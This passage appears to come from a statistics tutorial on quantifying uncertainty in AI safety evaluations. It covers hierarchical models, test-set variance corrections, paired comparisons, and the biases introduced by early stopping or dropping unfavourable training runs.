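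A hierarchical model estimates the variation in scores at all levels together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits such models to repeated answers within prompts, prompts within topics, and topics within broader domains. The model moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further if the group has little data or if the groups differ little from one another. This is called partial pooling, and the paper recommends it especially for groups with fewer than 20 data points.

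*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later comparison using the same software, found that methods ignoring the layers gave biased estimates of performance. Resampling whole clusters accounted for the layers, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. In tests of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

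Such models can also allow for results that vary more than independent answers would. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often show this extra variation, especially for agents. Adding one parameter for it markedly improved their model's fit to results from a mathematics test and a tool-use test.

A hierarchical model still can't measure variance from a source that the experiment held fixed. If all five runs start from one pretrained model, the estimated variance between pretrained models comes entirely from the prior. A team might base that prior on results like those of Chang and colleagues, but it should tell readers that the estimate came from other models.

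### When the spread is too large

A finite set of prompts can also make the standard deviation across runs too *large* as an estimate of how much the models really differ in safety. Two equally safe models will usually get different scores on 200 requests, because each happens to fail on a few that the other refuses.

Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured how much accuracy varied between runs for 60,000 trained image classifiers. The standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points on the test images, but only an estimated 0.033 on an unlimited supply of similar images. Most of the apparent difference between seeds therefore came from the particular images in the test.

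Jordan's unbiased estimate of the true variance is

(N/(N − 1)) × [variance of test scores − (1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the share of runs that get question i wrong. The sum is the variance the test scores would have if every run made its errors independently on each question, so the formula keeps only the excess.

Multiplying each observed pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) by n/(n − 1) corrects for estimating pᵢ from only a handful of runs. For the invented 200 requests, the variance to subtract is 2.6, leaving 16.5 − 2.6 = 13.9. This lowers the estimated standard deviation between models from 4.06 to 3.7 points, while c4 on its own raises it to 4.32. At five seeds, the adjustment for the finite test is therefore larger than the c4 correction and in the opposite direction. With so few runs, the adjustment is also very noisy and can even give a negative variance.

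The gap between the two standard deviations nearly disappears when the models differ in their underlying accuracy. For the classifiers trained for only four passes over the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test images and an estimated 0.52 on the distribution those images came from. Nearly all the variation in Jordan's unstable fine-tuning runs also reflected real differences between models, so a team that fine-tunes language models may have little test-set noise to subtract.

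This adjustment is only for describing spread. The standard error of the mean should use the full s, because chance failures on particular requests affect the mean.

### Comparisons that cancel the shared part

Anything that affects two methods' scores equally cancels out of the difference between them. Testing both methods on the same prompts therefore usually gives a more precise comparison, provided the team analyses the difference on each prompt instead of combining two separate standard errors. If two models' scores have equal variance across prompts and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's example uses these assumptions and gives the reduction as a third, but its own figures give a half.) *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents another evaluation package, makes paired comparison one of its governing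 principles for the same reason.

The same idea works for pretrained models. A team with five pretrained models could apply the old training method and a new one separately to each, then compute a t-interval from the five differences. Each model's general level of safety cancels out of its difference, and the spread of the differences shows how much the new method's benefit depends on the pretrained model it is applied to.

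A comparison on only one pretrained model can still mislead, because one side may do better on that particular model. When one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one of Chang and colleagues' models, the order reversed on a second model 2 percent of the time if both models came from the same pretraining run, and 25 percent of the time if they came from different runs on the same data. Comparing two sets of pretraining data using one model trained on each gave a different order from the six-model averages in 23 percent of cases.

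### Stopping early and dropping runs

Dependence can come from how a team decides when to stop or which runs to keep, as well as from how it makes the runs. A team that adds seeds until its error bar looks short enough will, like the river crews, tend to stop when s happens to be low.

Willink (2015), in *Type A evaluation of measurement uncertainty*, used normal data to simulate experimenters who decide when to stop measuring based on their results so far. Under one rule, the experimenter starts with two measurements and stops as soon as s/√n falls to a chosen target. When σ was about 2.5 times the target, s² was 45 percent too low on average, which corresponds to an error bar about 26 percent too short. Starting with three measurements reduced the worst bias in s² to 31 percent. Under another rule, the experimenter stops once the 95 percent t-interval is narrow enough, and the interval's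 coverage could fall to 88 percent. Dividing s by c4 doesn't solve the problem, because c4 is calculated for an n fixed in advance.

Willink's simplest remedy is to take at least four measurements and use s/√(n − 2) instead of s/√n, both for deciding when to stop and for reporting. The worst bias in s² is then 5.5 percent, and a t-interval with n − 3 degrees of freedom has coverage of at least about 94.5 percent. In the worked example, using s/√(n − 2) would raise the standard error from 1.82 to 2.35 points.

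A two-stage design, due to the statistician Charles Stein, avoids the problem completely for normal data. The team makes a fixed number of runs, uses their s to calculate how many it needs in total, and then makes the rest without looking again. To get an interval of ±3 points from the five scores in the worked example, it would need

(2.776 × 4.06/3)² = 14.1

runs, rounded up to 15. It would make ten more and report the mean of all 15, plus or minus three points. Willink notes the drawback that the later runs do not improve the estimate of σ.

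Stopping early can be reasonable when the software is designed for it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software that stops repeating a prompt once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough, or once further answers barely narrow it. If the measured success rate is below 1 percent, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success appears. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned answers each, the software would have avoided between 57 and 97 percent of the answers and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

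These trials show that stopping early barely changed the scores, but not that the intervals had the right coverage. None of the nine had a success rate below 1 percent, so Pilditch tested that safeguard separately. The method also relies on hundreds of answers from one model, and a team with three training seeds has far less data.

A stopping rule based on the mean biases the mean itself. Suppose a recipe's true average is exactly at a safety limit, and the team stops after one run if the score is below the limit but otherwise makes a second run and averages the two. If scores are normally distributed, the reported result will be about 0.2σ too low on average. Each run is unbiased, but the team averages high first scores with a second run and reports low ones unchanged.

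Dropping runs has a similar effect. If the team in the worked example decides that the seed with 20 percent unsafe responses "failed" and leaves it out, the mean falls from 14 to 12.5 percent and s from 4.06 to 2.65. The upper end of the 95 percent t-interval falls from 19.0 to 16.7, so the recipe now meets the invented limit of 18 percent. Dividing the new s by c4(4) would raise it only to 2.87.

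Leaving out a run is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with its score, such as a power cut. It can also be legitimate if the team would screen out a model like the one from that run before release, but then the claim covers only models that pass the screening. The team should write down the screening rule before it sees any unsafe rates, and report how many runs the rule removed.
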